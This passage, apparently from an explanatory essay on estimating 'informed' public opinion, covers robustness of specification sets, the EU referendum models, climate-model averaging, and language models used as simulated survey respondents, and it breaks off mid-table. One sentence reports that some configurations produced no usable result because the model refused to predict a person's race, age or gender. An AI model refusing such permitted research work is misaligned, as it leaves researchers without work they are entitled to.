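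Results on trust in institutions were more robust. Satisfaction with the government, education and feelings about household income were stable predictors with the expected sign. In a later summary, *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas wrote that their findings do not mean that nothing is robust.

They also tested which choices caused the instability. They drew a specification at random, changed one choice, and recorded whether the result moved between positive, negative and not significant, repeating this 50,000 times for each variable. Changing the sample or the outcome measure mattered most, and changing the covariates mattered relatively little. A logistic model and a neural network led to the same conclusion. This is a problem for common practice, because most robustness checks vary mainly the covariates.

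Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist at LMU Munich, replied in a letter to the same journal that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions. Auspurg argues that combining specifications mechanically and selecting them by how well they fit the data severely overestimates uncertainty (LMU Munich (2025), in *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*). Auspurg's rules for a justified set exclude inferior statistical methods, samples and measures that are not equivalent, and models that omit confounders or include post-treatment variables. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, as home ownership does in the town, while a post-treatment variable is itself affected by the supposed cause. When Auspurg applied the rules to one of the four topics, only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed, or one in eighty (Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and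 Bad Controls*).

Ganslmeier and Vlandas had anticipated part of this criticism. They tried discarding regressions in which the variable of interest was strongly correlated with a covariate, and separately tried keeping only the best-fitting tenth of the models. The results hardly changed. But a model can fit well without estimating the right effect. If the town's analyst held constant how people planned to vote in a referendum on the bus tax, the model would predict their opinions very well. It would also show almost no effect of knowledge, because knowledge affects both opinions and voting plans. Ganslmeier and Vlandas also showed that a random sample of their models gives much the same picture as the full set. Sampling saves computing time, but it does not address Auspurg's criticism, since a random sample contains about the same share of bad models.

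In October, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) responded in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers do not agree on which specifications are justified. The fixed-effects model that Auspurg favours can increase bias, and omitting a variable can bias a result, as can including the wrong one. A theory about unions and welfare might apply to all rich countries, to the European Union or only to Western Europe. Researchers on democracy use three competing indices, which often disagree. Narrowing the set in advance, they wrote, "risks assuming away what sensitivity analyses are meant to explore". They added that over 65% of the estimates in Auspurg's own restricted set were not significant, so that set did not show a robust link between union density and social spending either.

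This last point is weaker than it sounds, because a non-significant estimate may still be positive but too imprecise to rule out zero. The original study's most surprising finding was that the same variable could have significant effects in opposite directions, and the reply does not report that this happens within Auspurg's set.

Still, thoughtful analysts working separately often get different answers. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in Nature in April 2026, reports independent reanalyses of the data behind 100 published studies, with at least five analysts per study and peer assessment of whether their methods were appropriate. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. A few thoughtful models chosen by one person may therefore differ from those chosen by another. This doesn't mean that two thirds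 of the findings were wrong, because different estimates can support the same conclusion.

Okubo, a sociologist at Toyo University, thinks each side's criticism of the other is correct. Anyone can check whether a model uses an inferior method. But whether a variable is a confounder or a post-treatment variable depends on what causes what, which researchers often cannot determine from the data. Okubo proposes writing down each rival account of the causes, working out which specifications are valid under it, and reporting the results separately for each account.

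He tried this on the extra pay that union members receive. Researchers disagree about whether occupation and industry influence who joins a union or are partly results of joining. When Okubo pooled all the specifications, the finding looked fragile, and one estimate in five was negative. But under each of the six causal accounts that allowed an estimate, the extra pay was positive and statistically significant. Under a seventh, in which occupation is both a cause and a result of joining, no choice of covariates could give a valid answer. Separating the specifications by causal account does not always strengthen a finding. When Okubo re-examined a claim that hurricanes with female names are deadlier, it remained weak under every account.

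In estimating informed opinion, Auspurg's strict approach suits some choices and Ganslmeier and Vlandas's open approach suits others. Auspurg fixes the question, then removes the models that don't answer it. A designer who has settled on a civics test should do the same, and has no reason to keep a model that leaves out home ownership. But the definition of "informed" should stay open, because a designer who fixes it decides alone what the public ought to know, and dropping the other definitions hides that decision.

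### Narrow sets and wide sets

A supporter of the bus tax could build a narrow set of specifications from the civics test alone. With home ownership held constant, the estimates are 56% and 58%, which look like a consensus. This set leaves out the 45% estimate based on facts about the bus plan.

An opponent of the tax could do better with a very wide set of specifications. If the estimates run from 40% to 65%, the council may decide that informed opinion is too uncertain to act on and go back to the ordinary survey, where reported support is 46% and the tax fails. A designer who wants the fallback result can therefore get it by making informed opinion look unclear, without having to show what an informed public would want.

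A wide set also makes it easier for people to find a specification that supports their view. *Visualizing vastness*, a paper on how to chart these analyses, uses a simulated example with 1,024 specifications. The effect was positive and significant in 42% of them, not significant in 57%, and negative and significant in 1%. Somebody convinced that the effect is negative could cite any of the roughly ten specifications in that 1%.

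A designer who reports a large set of specifications instead of a single estimate can still influence the results by choosing what goes into the set. Orben and Przybylski concluded from one such set that any link between teenagers' well-being and digital technology use is small. Jean Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices, built their own set from the same data, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being. Rohrer and colleagues warn that every researcher may end up with a personal multiverse.

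### Rules for admission

Del Giudice and Gangestad expected the objection that researchers could cherry-pick the options that suit them. They answer that researchers must justify each classification in detail, with evidence or theory, so that others can challenge it. Rohrer and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because classifying options depends on the researcher's knowledge of the subject and of statistics, unknowns are common, and researchers who have not committed to a plan in advance can declare two options equivalent to help a preferred result.

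Four rules are available, and each has its own weakness.

| Rule | What it prevents | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification for every option | Options that nobody would defend in public | Find a respectable reason for a convenient choice |
| Nomination by each side | Leaving out options that hurt the designer's side | Nominate weak options to blur the result |
| Review by independent experts | Weak or redundant options | Choose experts who agree with the designer |
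| Deadline before anyone sees results | Choosing options by the answers they give | Use old data whose results are already familiar |

A written justification needs a minimum standard. Okubo asks the analyst to support each rival causal claim with either a source or an explicit argument for treating it as hypothetical, and to state which they have used. The possibility that someone might disagree is not a sufficient reason to admit a rival claim.

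Nomination brings in options that the designer overlooks or would prefer to leave out. Okubo advises analysts to ask the colleague most likely to dispute a finding to describe the causal account under which it would fail, and to include the least favourable account they can defend. In the town, opponents of the tax would nominate the test on the bus plan. They might also nominate many unreliable tests, so nominations should have to meet the same written standard as the designer's own options.

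Linde and colleagues recommend a registered report, in which independent experts judge the plan before the analysis and can reject implausible options and remove near-copies. Linde and colleagues also want the final report to list the excluded options as well as the included ones. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers removed bad options or inconvenient ones.

A deadline works best if it falls before the survey takes place. Political scientists have analysed the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys for decades, so a designer who knows the published findings can register a plan before analysing the data and still have a good idea of the results.

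The rules work best when each side first nominates options and gives its reasons, reviewers then accept or reject them in writing, and the designer publishes dated lists of the accepted and rejected options before anyone collects data. This limits the designer's choices and makes most of the remaining ones public. It also gives reviewers some of the designer's power, so the two sides should agree on who the reviewers are.

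### Signs of a stacked set

A reader who wasn't involved can still check for several warning signs.

- **The set is wide on technical choices and narrow on political ones.** A report might boast of 10,000 combinations of personal characteristics but use one knowledge test and one opinion question. In Ganslmeier and Vlandas's four topics, the measure of the outcome mattered much more than the covariates, so such a set could leave the most important choices untested.
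- **An obvious option is missing.** If earlier studies of the same policy used a specification that the report leaves out, the report should say why.
- **One weak option causes all the disagreement.** In the town, every civics specification that shows a tie leaves out home ownership. If removing one option makes the disagreement disappear, the case for that option deserves a close look.
- **The alternatives all push the same way.** A designer might offer three tests of the facts about a bus tax, each built around its cost to households.
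- **The set changed after the data arrived.** Comparing the registered list with the reported one will show this. Some changes are innocent, since certain models turn out not to run on the actual data, but the report should name those too.

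## Running and combining the specifications: a simulated informed vote on EU membership

Once the designer has chosen which specifications to run, someone has to turn the results into a decision. Ahlstrom-Vij did this on a small scale for the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership, in which 48.1% voted Remain and 51.9% Leave. He estimated how an informed public would have voted, got three different figures, and proposed averaging them.

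### From 2,194 interviews to one estimate

Interviewers for the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, questioned 2,194 people in 2017. Of these, 902 said they had voted Remain, 893 said Leave, 348 had not voted and 51 did not know. Ahlstrom-Vij removed the "don't knows", treated the non-voters as missing, and dropped everyone who had skipped a question used in his models. That left 1,467 people, of whom 49.4% reported voting Remain.

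This is routine data cleaning, but it changed which side was ahead. Among all 1,795 people who reported a vote, Remain led by nine votes, with 50.3%. So information turns a Remain minority into a majority only if the analyst starts from the cleaned sample of 1,467.

The knowledge test consisted of six true-or-false statements, which Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, list in full:

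- Polling stations close at 10 pm on election day.
- Candidates for parliament must pay a deposit.
- Only taxpayers may vote in a general election.
- The Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation.
- MPs from different parties sit on parliamentary committees.
- There are about 100 MPs.

None of the six questions concerns the EU. Ahlstrom-Vij left out two because they were so easy that they didn't separate knowledgeable people from the rest. He scored the other four with item response theory, a method that gives more credit for questions that separate people well. Anyone with the top score, 0.83, counted as fully informed.

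He then applied the regression method, raising everyone's score to 0.83. This put informed support for Remain at 54.5%, an information effect of 5.1 points.

### Three models and their average

To see whether the result depended on what he held constant, Ahlstrom-Vij ran two more models.

| Model | What it holds constant | Fit | Informed support for Remain | Information effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
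| Main | Demographic details, party identity, union membership | 0.20 | 54.5% | +5.1 |
| Demographic | Demographic details only | 0.14 | 55.7% | +6.3 |
| Authoritarianism | Everything in the main model, plus a score for authoritarian attitudes | 0.24 | 51.9% | +2.5 |

The fit figure is McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when a model predicts votes no better than the overall result does and rises as the predictions improve.

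Ahlstrom-Vij's main model includes party and union membership because he regards them as central to a person's political self. Without them, he thinks, the simulation might describe a different person of the same age and income. He also ran a model that leaves them out, because they are partly attitudes, which information might change.

The authoritarianism score came from three questions on young people's respect for traditional British values, the death penalty, and tougher sentences. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave it out because he thinks knowledge affects such leanings, but he accepts that another analyst could reasonably include it.

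As the three models' variables come closer to being political opinions, the models fit better and their information effects shrink. An analyst who picked the best-fitting model would choose the authoritarianism model, which Ahlstrom-Vij doubts most, and would get the smallest effect. Its estimate of 51.9% is also not clearly above half, because the margin of error for a random sample of 1,467 people is about 2.6 points.

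The mean of the three estimates is 54.0%. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that the average of an "ensemble" of reasonable models could decide a real modelled election. Statisticians can find out which variables predict opinion strongly, but he expects philosophical disagreement about which ones to hold constant. An average lets the election go ahead without settling that disagreement. He does not say who would decide which models are reasonable.

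He also tried a model in which informed people could abstain. The Remain share was 55%, and predicted turnout rose from 87% to 93%.

### What the three models share

All three models in the ensemble use the same four test statements to define "informed", the same 1,467 people, the same logistic form and the same question about how people voted. They differ only in which characteristics of people they hold constant. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the result doesn't depend much on which characteristics the designer chooses, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold under other definitions of "informed", such as knowing how much the UK paid into the EU budget.

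Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. Suppose people who enjoy politics do better on the test and are also more likely to support Remain for reasons unrelated to what they know. If this adds five points to every estimate, the correct figures are 49.5%, 50.7% and 46.9%, and their mean is 49.0%. Adding more models that use the same test and omit interest in politics would not remove the error.

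The second analysis of the survey gives some idea of how much the ensemble missed. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen changed several choices at once:

- They kept all six statements.
- They filled in missing answers statistically and included non-voters, which gave them 2,067 people.
- They weighted respondents to make the sample more representative of the electorate.
- They replaced the sliding knowledge score with a yes-or-no variable. About 26% of the sample counted as fully informed.
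- They gave extra weight to people whose level of knowledge was unusual for their age, gender, income and education, so that informed and uninformed people would be easier to compare. One respondent had a weight of 120, when the average was 2, and they cut it to 48.

They also changed their minds about including party in the model. Learning where the parties stand can change which party someone supports, so they treated party support as partly a result of knowledge and preferred the model without it. That model estimated informed support for Remain at 58.7%, compared with 57.8% for the model with party.

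The earlier estimates ran from 51.9% to 55.7%, so the two ranges do not overlap, even though the survey and one of the analysts were the same. The spread of the first three models was therefore a very poor guide to the uncertainty. So many choices changed together that it is impossible to tell which mattered most. All five estimates put Remain ahead, however, which is decent evidence that the direction of the effect holds across these choices, at least when the definition of "informed" comes from this set of statements.

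The size of the effect also depends on the starting point. Ahlstrom-Vij measured it from the 49.4% of his sample who reported voting Remain, while Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen measured it from the official 48.1% and reported a shift of up to 10.6 points. If the people who agreed to be interviewed differed from the electorate in ways the weights did not correct, using the official result includes that difference in the estimated effect of information. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen also suggested, from studies of past elections, that an effect of more than about three points is substantial. The authoritarianism model's effect of 2.5 points is below that threshold, and they did not run such a model.

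### One model, one vote

Climate scientists have argued for years about averages of this kind. Reports have often averaged projections from different research groups' climate models, counting every model equally. Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, called this the "one-model-one-vote" approach and illustrated the problem with a garden party host who reads a newspaper's weather forecast to decide whether to put up a tent. Reading a second newspaper should add little confidence, because all newspaper forecasts come from the same few weather models.

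Climate models have a similar problem. The main international collection then held about 25, but several institutions had contributed two or three that shared code, data and developers. Knutti cited work suggesting that the 25 behaved like only five to ten independent models.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra estimates. If the errors are of similar size, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n estimates are worth

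```
n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

independent ones. A correlation of 0.17 is enough to reduce 25 models to about five. Nobody has measured the correlation for the three EU models, but it must be high, since they use the same people and the same test. If it were 0.8, the three would be worth about 1.2 independent estimates, and a hundred more like them would still be worth less than 1.25.

Knutti also warned that some results are "perfectly robust... yet wrong", because many models can share the same structural faults. He suspected a social cause too, since it is more comfortable to be close to the consensus when nobody can measure a quantity directly. He thought scientists would probably learn more from an extreme model that might fail than from another one near the consensus. For the EU vote, a test of facts about trade, immigration and the cost of membership would be far more informative than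 a fourth model with a slightly different list of characteristics.

The obvious remedy is to count some models more than others. In 2017 Knutti and colleagues proposed giving less weight to models that simulate today's climate badly or duplicate other models. Collins, in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, called the scheme "a step forward but not the final word". According to *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in Nature, the latest assessment by the UN's climate panel weights models by how well they reproduce other evidence. But Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* noted that, without shared guidance, many analysts still treat all models alike or invent their own filters. In October 2026, *ClimateBench v2.0* described equal weighting as the prevailing approach, despite growing evidence against it.

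Designers of informed-opinion estimates can copy only half of this remedy. They can give less weight to specifications that are copies of others, but they have no comparable way to give more weight to the accurate ones. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) weighted 37 climate models by how well they matched observed temperatures, and tested the method on held-back data. There is no record of an informed referendum against which to check the EU models. Their fit figures measure how well they predict the votes people reported, not the votes people would cast if informed. Weighting by fit would lower the average slightly, from 54.0% to 53.7%, because the authoritarianism model would get the most weight.

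### Rules for combining, and how to game them

The simplest ways to combine specifications are to take the mean, to take the median (the middle value), or to announce a verdict only if every specification agrees. The table below starts from Ahlstrom-Vij's three estimates and adds invented ones, as someone who wanted Leave to win might do. A near-copy is a specification that differs only trivially from another, for example in where one age group ends and the next begins. In the last column, the three original models form one family and the additions another, and the result is the mean of the family means.

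| Invented addition | Mean | Median | Do all agree on Remain? | Mean of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 54.5% | Yes | 54.0% |
| One at 48% | 52.5% | 53.2% | No | 51.0% |
| One outlier at 37% | 49.8% | 53.2% | No | 45.5% |
| Three near-copies at 46% | 50.02% | 48.95% | No | 50.02% |
| Seven near-copies at 48% | 49.8% | 48.0% | No | 51.0% |

Someone can pull the mean below 50% by adding one extreme estimate or many moderate ones. Six near-copies at 48% leave it just above 50%, and a seventh takes it below. Seven near-copies of the demographic model would instead raise the mean to 55.2%, and a reader would see all ten specifications favouring Remain.

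The median resists the outlier because it doesn't depend on how far out an estimate lies, but it is more vulnerable than the mean to copies. Three copies at 46% push the median below 50%, while the mean stays just above it. To move the median across 50%, a manipulator needs only as many specifications on one side as there are on the other, provided the closest of them is farther from 50% than the closest on the other side.

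Requiring unanimity makes copying pointless, since one specification at 48% is enough to block the verdict. But it also gives a veto to anyone who can get a single specification admitted, and in a large set some specification will nearly always disagree. The designer therefore has a strong motive to keep out specifications that are likely to block a verdict. Somebody also has to choose a fallback for when there is no verdict. For the EU vote, using the actual referendum result would mean leaving and keeping the existing policy would mean staying, so in a close case whoever chose the fallback would in effect choose the result.

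Capping the weight of each family directly limits the influence of copies. Seven specifications at 48% count as one family, so the average drops only to 51.0%. But a cap can also give an outlier more weight. The specification at 37% has a quarter of the weight under the simple mean but half as a family of its own, and the average falls to 45.5%. Caps are therefore safe only with strict admission rules that stop anyone from gaining half the weight with one bad regression.

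The designer also has to define a family. Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 climate models through their code, focusing on how they represent the atmosphere, and found 12 main families. They also found that weighting by ancestry partly explains why the last two generations of models disagreed about how much the planet warms. Jiang and colleagues grouped runs only if they came from the same named model, and got 37 families from 51 runs. Both definitions are reasonable, but they would give quite different weights to models that share code under different names.

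Small changes in the grouping can decide a vote. If the seven near-copies at 48% form one family, Remain has 51.0%. Splitting them into two families lowers this to just over 50.0%, and splitting them into three lowers it to 49.5%, so Remain loses even though no new estimates have been added.

Specifications for estimating informed opinion are most sensibly grouped by knowledge test. Those that rely on the same test share its faults, so they should count as one family however many ways the analyst varies the model. Ahlstrom-Vij's three models therefore count once between them, and the two from the later article probably belong in the same family. The designer should define the families before seeing any results. It also helps to publish the weighted and unweighted figures together, as Collins advises climate scientists to do, so that readers can see how much the weighting changed the result.

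### When to leave the estimates apart

Averaging makes sense when specifications are different attempts to measure the same thing and nobody has a good reason to prefer one. For example, if an analyst fills in missing answers at random, averaging the results of twenty runs reduces the noise.

Averaging makes little sense across rival definitions of "informed". In the invented town, informed support for the bus tax was 58% under the civics test and 45% under the test about the bus plan. The mean is 51.5%, a narrow majority for the tax, but it describes neither a public that knows civics nor one that knows the bus plan. Equal weighting also assumes that the two kinds of knowledge matter equally, which is the question people disagree about. Knutti had a similar doubt about averaging climate models, which smooths out regional patterns. He thought it unclear whether the result is physically meaningful.

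Averaging is also a poor way to settle a disagreement about causes. If people's party identity depends on what they know, a model that holds party constant gives the wrong answer, and averaging it with the right one keeps part of the error. This hardly matters for the EU vote, since including party changes the estimate by only about one point in either article. Authoritarianism matters more. The model that includes it gives 51.9%, and adding it to the other two lowers Ahlstrom-Vij's mean from 55.1% to 54.0%. If he is right that this model constrains the effect of information inappropriately, the average is too low. If he is wrong, 51.9% may be the best of the three estimates, and the average makes the vote look less close than it would have been.

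A researcher can report the estimates separately, but an election has to produce a winner, so modelled democracy needs a rule for combining them. One possibility is to average only within each definition of "informed", and to let the estimates override the ballot only if every definition gives the same winner. To block an override, an opponent would then need an entire definition that passes the admission rules, not just one odd regression. The rule still favours whoever won the ballot, which may be the right bias for a scheme that proposes to overrule voters. In the EU case, the civics test favours Remain, but that result could replace the Leave vote only if a test of knowledge about the EU itself also favoured Remain.

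## When language models stand in for the public

Testing a new definition of "informed" usually requires a new survey, because existing surveys didn't ask the right questions. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead answer survey questions in the role of any person a researcher describes. To try another definition, the researcher only has to change a few lines of text. Researchers call a set of such answers a silicon sample. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, notes that social scientists already use silicon samples widely and that companies such as Ipsos and Qualtrics market synthetic respondents.

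### Building an informed silicon sample

To simulate the invented town's opinion on the bus tax, a designer would take five steps.

1. Write a short description of each resident, such as a 45-year-old tenant who works as a nurse and has no car. This description is the persona.
2. Put the persona into a prompt, which is the text the model receives, and tell the model to answer as that person.
3. Add the question and the permitted answers.
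4. Use a program to sort each reply into "for" or "against", and set aside any that it cannot read.
5. Repeat this for all 1,000 residents and count the answers.

The count is an estimate of what the town thinks now. To estimate informed opinion, the designer has to change the prompt, and researchers have tried three ways to do this. The first adds a briefing of facts or arguments before the question. The second simulates a debate by showing each persona what several others have written, then asking the question again. The third tells the model to work out which option would best serve the person's interests over many years, instead of predicting their vote.

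Each of these is an idealization, but some are easier for a reader to inspect than others. Anyone can read a briefing and object that it leaves something out. When a model infers someone's long-term interests, it draws on what it learned in training, and nobody has a list of the facts it used.

The designer also has at least five new choices to make.

- **Model.** Several companies offer dozens of models, which often give different answers.
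- **Persona.** The description can be as short as an age and a sex, or as long as a life story.
- **Wording.** The same question and instructions can take many forms.
- **Option order.** Either answer can come first.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At 0 the model picks the most likely word each time.

Six models, three kinds of persona, five wordings, two orders and four temperatures make 720 specifications for one question and one briefing. Researchers also have to decide how to turn replies into data. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reports that they often overlook this step or treat it as a technical detail, although it could affect the results. Comparing a few prompts doesn't solve the problem, since it finds only the best of the prompts the researcher thought of.

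### How far the choices move the answer

Cummins measured the effect of these choices on data from 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires, one on belief that people generally get what they deserve and the other on preference between European Americans and African Americans. Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 configurations, which combined nine models, several settings for temperature or reasoning effort, three amounts of personal detail, and three ways of presenting the questions.

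The two scores had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but in the silicon samples it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1 and a detailed persona. With the same model and persona, the correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. A configuration that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so no configuration was best overall.

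The sample was small, which accounts for some of the error. When Cummins repeatedly split the real people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, close to the silicon samples' typical error of 0.26. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the spread between configurations, because they all simulated the same people and the spread was just as wide among the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of 0.

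A second experiment tested a well-known 2023 result from Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who had reported that GPT-3 could reproduce the relationships among American voters' answers, such as the one between party and church attendance. Cummins repeated the exercise for 500 respondents with 66 configurations. Thirteen gave no usable result, in some cases because the model refused to predict a person's race, age or gender. In the other 53, the correlation between the human pattern and the simulated one ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 in the original study. Depending on which configuration they used, a researcher could have concluded that silicon samples work well or hardly at all.

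The design choice that most affects a model's answers depends on the issue. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh adapted the specification curve, a chart that ranks the results of all specifications, to prompts. They tested 2,592 combinations of choices, using six models and three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variation in answers and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. A designer who has checked several models on one issue therefore can't assume that the same check will be enough for the next.

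Even the order of the options can change a model's answers. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had language models choose between pairs of policy proposals in place of the 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians who had already done so. Even with the temperature set to 0, which turns off random sampling, swapping the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the answers, depending on the model, prompt and country.

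In the French and Brazilian tests, two of the three models leaned towards the proposal shown first, and the third leaned towards the one shown second. Suppose a model simulates the town, and swapping "for" and "against" changes 20% of its answers, always in favour of whichever comes first. If listing "for" first gives 60% support for the tax, listing it second gives 40%. The designer can therefore produce a majority for or against the tax by choosing the order, without changing the wording of the question. Running both orders and averaging the results removes most of this problem, and there is no good reason not to do it.

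Clearer prompts did not reliably make the simulated people more like the real ones. The original prompts gave each person's political position as a bare number, and Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then added a note saying which end of the scale was left and which was right. This changed 21% to 28% of one model's choices, and the divide between left and right moved closer to the human pattern in all three countries. But the share of choices that matched those of the real person rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points. In Chile, on a common set of test choices, the language models matched the real person 53% to 61% of the time, while a simple statistical model of which proposals were generally popular did so 68% of the time.

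### Simulating a poll that really happened

All these experiments compare simulated people with people as they are. Checking an estimate of *informed* opinion requires people who have become informed, such as the participants in a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea. The poll asked whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Before receiving any information, 57.0% of the panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction. The figure was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day discussion session.

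Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce this with six language models. They selected 498 people from the poll's first survey to match the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age, and turned each into a persona with an age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens answered the question, read a short summary of each side's arguments, and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the percentage who supported resuming construction among those who took a side.

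| | Before information | After the briefing | After the debate | After a debate with sides restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 52.8 |
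| Average of the six | 54.8 | 45.5 | 41.5 | 51.0 |

At the start, the six models' figures for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, with three on each side of the question. After the debate they ranged only from 31% to 49%, and all six had a majority for halting, while the real panel had a clear majority for resuming. The debate brought the models closer together but moved their average from about 2 points away from the panel's figure to about 18. A designer who treated agreement between models as a sign of reliability would have trusted the figures from the debate and reported the wrong majority.

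For the last column, Jang and colleagues added one line to the prompt for the first round of debate, telling each simulated citizen which side the real person had originally taken. This flipped the verdict in five of the six models to a majority for resuming. They reached the right answer for a poor reason, since the simulation was mostly repeating people's original survey answers. Between 30% and 49% of the simulated citizens who received the line had just chosen the other side after reading the briefing, and at least 88% of them ended up on the side named in the line.

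The debate itself had very little effect. When Jang and colleagues had the simulated citizens speak for three rounds without seeing what anyone else had written, a "sealed monologue", the final figures were within 9 points of the debate's. The apparent source of an argument mattered more. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of simulated citizens changed sides after reading an opposing argument labelled as another participant's. The figure was 34% when the label said the argument came from an expert, 75% when there was no label, and 93% when the label said it was the citizen's own previous statement. A designer laying out a transcript probably wouldn't think of the labels as a political choice.

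All six models could correctly report the real poll's outcome when asked directly, so one might have expected them to do better. When Jang and colleagues reran the simulation with an invented name for the plant, no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel. However, changing the name and removing the date lowered GPT-6-luna's starting figure from 69.5% to 43.2%.

The simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which had expert presentations, time for questions, and moderators. The two summaries were only about 340 Korean characters each, and the researchers wrote them. A fuller simulation might follow the panel more closely after the briefing. But it wouldn't correct the starting figures, which differed significantly from the panel's in five of the six models before any reading or discussion.

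### Errors that every specification shares

Running many specifications is a good way to detect an unstable estimate. The Korean starting figures were spread over 60 points, which would deter anyone from relying on a single model. But this method doesn't reveal errors that all the specifications share, and silicon samples have several such errors.

In a separate test of eight questions on environmental and family policy, Jang and colleagues compared 640 Korean personas with national surveys. They described the personas to GPT-6-sol in four ways.

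| Information about each person | Average distance from the real population |
|---|---|
| Full life story | 31 points |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 points |
| "You are a South Korean citizen" | 39 points |
| Nothing | 41 points |

Adding demographic details helped a little, but adding a life story didn't help further. With full personas, the other five models were 23 to 31 points away from the population.

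One question asked whether the government should support marriage and childbirth with larger tax benefits or with cash. Among real Koreans, 56% preferred tax benefits. Among simulated respondents, that share ranged from 0% to 15% across the four kinds of persona and from 2% to 11% across the six models. The simulations showed near-unanimous support for cash whichever model or persona the designer picked, so the result was very robust but wrong about which side had the majority.

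Simulated publics are also much too uniform. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed real and simulated people on a map of political preferences and measured how widely each group was spread. In their main comparisons, the simulated people had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real people, and their variance was smaller in all 270 repeated checks. In the Korean personas, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked an identical pair of answers about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. Crainic and colleagues found that simulated Democrats and Republicans were too far apart, with gaps 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the real ones on well-posed questions. These findings are compatible because a model that relies on a few facts about a person will make members of the same group too similar and can easily exaggerate the difference between groups.

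This uniformity can badly distort a majority. Suppose a model gives a tenant a 55% chance of favouring the bus tax and a homeowner a 52% chance. At a temperature of 0, it may give the likelier answer every time, so the whole simulated town would favour the tax. Raising the temperature should restore some variety, but when Jang and colleagues raised it to 1, the average distance from the population was still 31 points. The models' estimates of Korean opinion must also have been wrong.

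Simulated debates have the same fault. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analysed 1,980 discussions, each among five simulated participants, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The 11 model configurations produced discussions as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the groups started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Their views then moved further apart, whereas real participants' views usually move closer together during deliberation. Giving the simulated participants personas didn't restore the human pattern. A designer could find such a transcript thoughtful and balanced without realising that most of the public's opinions were missing.

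The likely cause is that companies train their models on much of the same text, as Flechtner points out. Six models therefore provide less information than six independent estimates, for the reason Knutti gave about climate models that share code. Under the grouping rule for informed-opinion estimates, all silicon samples that use the same briefing should probably count as one family, even if the models come from different companies.

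### Delegates, trustees and polls as the ideal

Prompting can also build a theory of good representation into an estimate. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as constituents would, from a trustee, who votes for what the trustee thinks is best for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested four language models in both roles, using biographies of 100 varied Americans written by GPT-4o. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored how well off the person would be in the short and long term after a "yes" and after a "no", and a formula combined the scores.

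One version of the formula is

```
U = w × (short-term score) + (1 − w) × (long-term score)
```

where w is the weight on the short term. The person "votes" for the option with the higher U. Suppose a model decides that the bus tax would give a tenant a score of 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and that having no tax would give 60 and 50. The tax wins if w is below 0.5 and loses if w is above it. No survey can settle what w should be, because it depends on how much a person's future ought to count against their present. The designer has to choose it.

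When Fulay and colleagues put most of the weight on the long term, answers on contested policies moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave without a persona. The share of votes matching the default rose from 57% to 72% with Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% with GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% when the models voted as delegates to 92% when they voted as trustees. The shift towards the default was greatest for Republican and low-income personas.

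The table gives support, in per cent, for four of the policies that Fulay and colleagues tested.

| Policy | Delegate, range of four models | Trustee, Claude Sonnet | Trustee, Claude Haiku | Trustee, GPT-4o | Trustee, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
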